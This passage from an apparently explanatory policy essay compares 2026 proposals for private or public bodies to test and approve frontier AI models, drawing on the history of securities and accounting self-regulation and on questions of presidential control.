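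The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, bases its advice on this difference. It would let private organizations do research, write standards, test models, audit companies and perhaps issue provisional certificates under published criteria. But it would have a federal agency make any decision that compels disclosure, punishes a company or stops a release, or at least review the decision before it takes effect. Cato also wants Congress to set deadlines for this review, decide whether a developer may release the model with safeguards during an appeal, and name the court that hears the case.

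The division fits the cases well, though a test can matter almost as much as a formal ban. If a model must pass before it can legally be sold, the private body that writes the test largely decides which models the public gets. The agency would need the power to question the test as well as the result, and a developer should be able to challenge both.

Voluntary standards can expose the body that writes them to legal liability. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers is a private body whose boiler code many states have written into law. In the mid-1960s, a company called Hydrolevel began selling a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at its main competitor was vice chairman of the society's relevant committee. In 1971, he helped obtain an official-looking letter suggesting that designs like Hydrolevel's broke the code, and his company's salespeople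 showed it to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though its leadership had not approved the letter.

A developer's employee on an AI committee could do similar damage by giving a slanted answer about whether a rival's model met a test. Giving the committee public authority would not make that safe either. In 2016, the appeals court in Washington struck down a law that gave the passenger railroad Amtrak a role in writing rules that affected freight railroads using the same tracks. It held that a company with its own commercial interests may not regulate its competitors. This is another reason to keep current developers off the voting board.

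### How securities self-regulation became federal

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later that decade, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". A 1938 law extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges and led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor.

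The Cato Institute describes what followed as the federalization of self-regulation. Gaps had emerged between what the private bodies did and what the market needed, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over them. More of their rules and disciplinary decisions became subject to federal approval or review. The SEC could also change their rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. The private bodies kept their staff and most of the daily work, but the government increasingly controlled how they did it.

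Federal review did not prevent a serious failure at the NASD. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which cost investors money. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give public representatives a majority on its board. In 2007, the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

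Public seats may not be enough to keep a board independent. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve an industry majority instead. The public majority was adopted after a scandal about thirty years ago, and SEC approval would end it.

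The Cato Institute accepts that some of the federal control was justified but sees a dilemma for AI. A loosely supervised private regulator may use public power without answering to the public, while a tightly supervised one acquires the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The dilemma is less severe for a body that only writes standards, since it needs less supervision. FASB, for example, has worked under the SEC since 1973 without becoming anything like a federal agency.

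### The 2026 proposals

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis's essay of July 14, proposes a US Standards Body for the most advanced models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and industry would provide most of its funding. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier" and write the tests for those models, perhaps updating them every quarter. It would consult the leading developers at first but should eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train for them.

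Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

The voluntary stage raises few constitutional problems. At the mandatory stage, a private body would decide which models the law covered, write the test and produce the result that could keep a model off the market. In his essay, Hassabis calls for federal oversight but does not explain who could overrule the body or hear a developer's appeal. After *Alpine*, a failed test should take effect only once a federal agency has reviewed it. A 30-day review would leave the agency little time for that unless it followed the testing from the start.

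The essay also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually risk breaking antitrust law, however good their reasons. Congress would probably have to authorize such a slowdown explicitly and put a federal agency in charge of it.

According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms and AI companies would help set its safety standards. The AI companies wanted something more predictable than the government's recent interventions. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to another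 model at the government's request before releasing it.

The SEC was an odd choice. It knows how to supervise a private regulator, but it has little expertise in biology or hacking, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have publicly traded shares. Bloomberg's sources could not say how the government would fund the new body or what the SEC would do. By September, Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan for a body that would report to a Treasury official instead.

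The draft executive order that The Information described as stalled would have created a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models. An order could have organized a voluntary scheme, but the president cannot on his own give a private body the power to punish companies. The administration had already chosen a voluntary approach in its June order on AI and national security. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the White House had abruptly canceled the signing of a nearly identical order in May, after prominent technology figures objected. Trump said at the time that he did not want a regulatory "blocker".

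*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would each create a public regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Both would rely on independent verification organizations for testing.

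The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have the government set the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. NIST's AI center could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew. The draft would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this timing the draft's biggest problem. The draft is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican supporter.

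These bills largely avoid the private nondelegation problem because a Senate-confirmed cabinet member would decide whether to block a model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also largely avoids it. Developers could contribute to the standards but not write them, and only the government could impose binding consequences. Each new set of standards would have to keep the public at least as safe as the last. That would stop a regulator from quietly weakening them, though people could disagree about whether a new test was weaker.

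The blueprint has the most detailed appeal process of these proposals. Senior officials could halt a model's development, use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to do so. This protects developers from an arbitrary ban. But evidence about a new model's dangers may take weeks to collect, so a judge who applied the test strictly could let a justified order lapse.

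| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Private body under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Eventually, nobody could deploy a model that failed the body's test |
| Treasury plan | Wall Street and AI companies jointly | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standards | Independent verification organizations | Government |
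| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator sets up the evaluations | Independent verification organizations | Government, through required approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |
| ARI blueprint | Government | Government, later with private verifiers | Government, subject to quick court review |

### Several boards instead of one

The Cato Institute would split the work among several private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. NIST's AI center would decide which models counted as frontier and set a minimum level of testing for everyone.

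An agency with biologists on staff is more likely than the SEC to notice that a toxin test is too easy. Smaller bodies would also have less power to abuse, and an agency could compare them. The plan leaves the main thresholds to a public body, which partly addresses the democratic objection to private standard setters.

But the most advanced models are general, so several bodies would have to test each one. Suppose four bodies test a harmless model and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one delays the release is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent. The bodies would also compete for the few people who are good at elicitation, which every dangerous capability test requires. And no existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

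The Cato Institute acknowledges that developers might try to get their models assigned to the most lenient body. A single standard setter with separate panels for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control would prevent this. The expert agencies could review the panels' drafts to keep much of the benefit of Cato's plan.

### Independence from the president

Gadinis favors an independent board for a different reason. President Trump dismissed FTC member Rebecca Slaughter in 2025, and she challenged the dismissal in court. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as putting every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the White House. On that reading, the president could fire the head of any new AI agency at will, and a developer could not count on the agency's rules lasting if the president's views changed or a new president took office.

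An official who fears dismissal may approve a favored company's model or hold up a rival's. Members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private standard setter, have no government job to lose. A private board that publishes its tests and its reasons would also make this favoritism harder to hide.

A private board's standard becomes binding only when a public authority recognizes it, and on Gadinis's reading that authority now answers to the president too. The president could have the SEC withdraw its recognition of FASB, refuse to approve its levy or adopt a different rule. He could do the same to an AI board through whichever agency recognized it. Congress could not simply remove the agency's power to overrule the board, because that power makes the private role constitutional.

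Giving the board its own public powers would not help either. If the government created the board and appointed its members, courts would probably treat it as part of the government. The PCAOB is legally a private corporation, but the Supreme Court treated it as governmental in 2010 and struck down its members' protection against dismissal. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, and his successor resigned in 2025, reportedly at the request of the new SEC chairman.

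Gadinis himself warns against trusting an organization's structure. He points out that OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to check its chief executive but failed when it tried. An AI board's charter could be just as weak if the president wanted a different test.

An independent board can still make political interference slower and more visible. Under standing recognition, its standards stay in force if the agency does nothing, so the president has to order a public step to stop one. Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons, take comments and defend the decision in court. Such requirements can work, as they did in 1983, when the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars because regulators had not adequately explained the repeal.

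Recognition by more than one government would also help. The IASB's standards apply in more than 140 jurisdictions, so no single government can abolish them, though the US can still create funding problems. California or Illinois could adopt an AI board's tests under its own laws, and none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state rules. A developer selling its models nationwide would then have a reason to keep using the tests even if the federal government stopped recognizing them.
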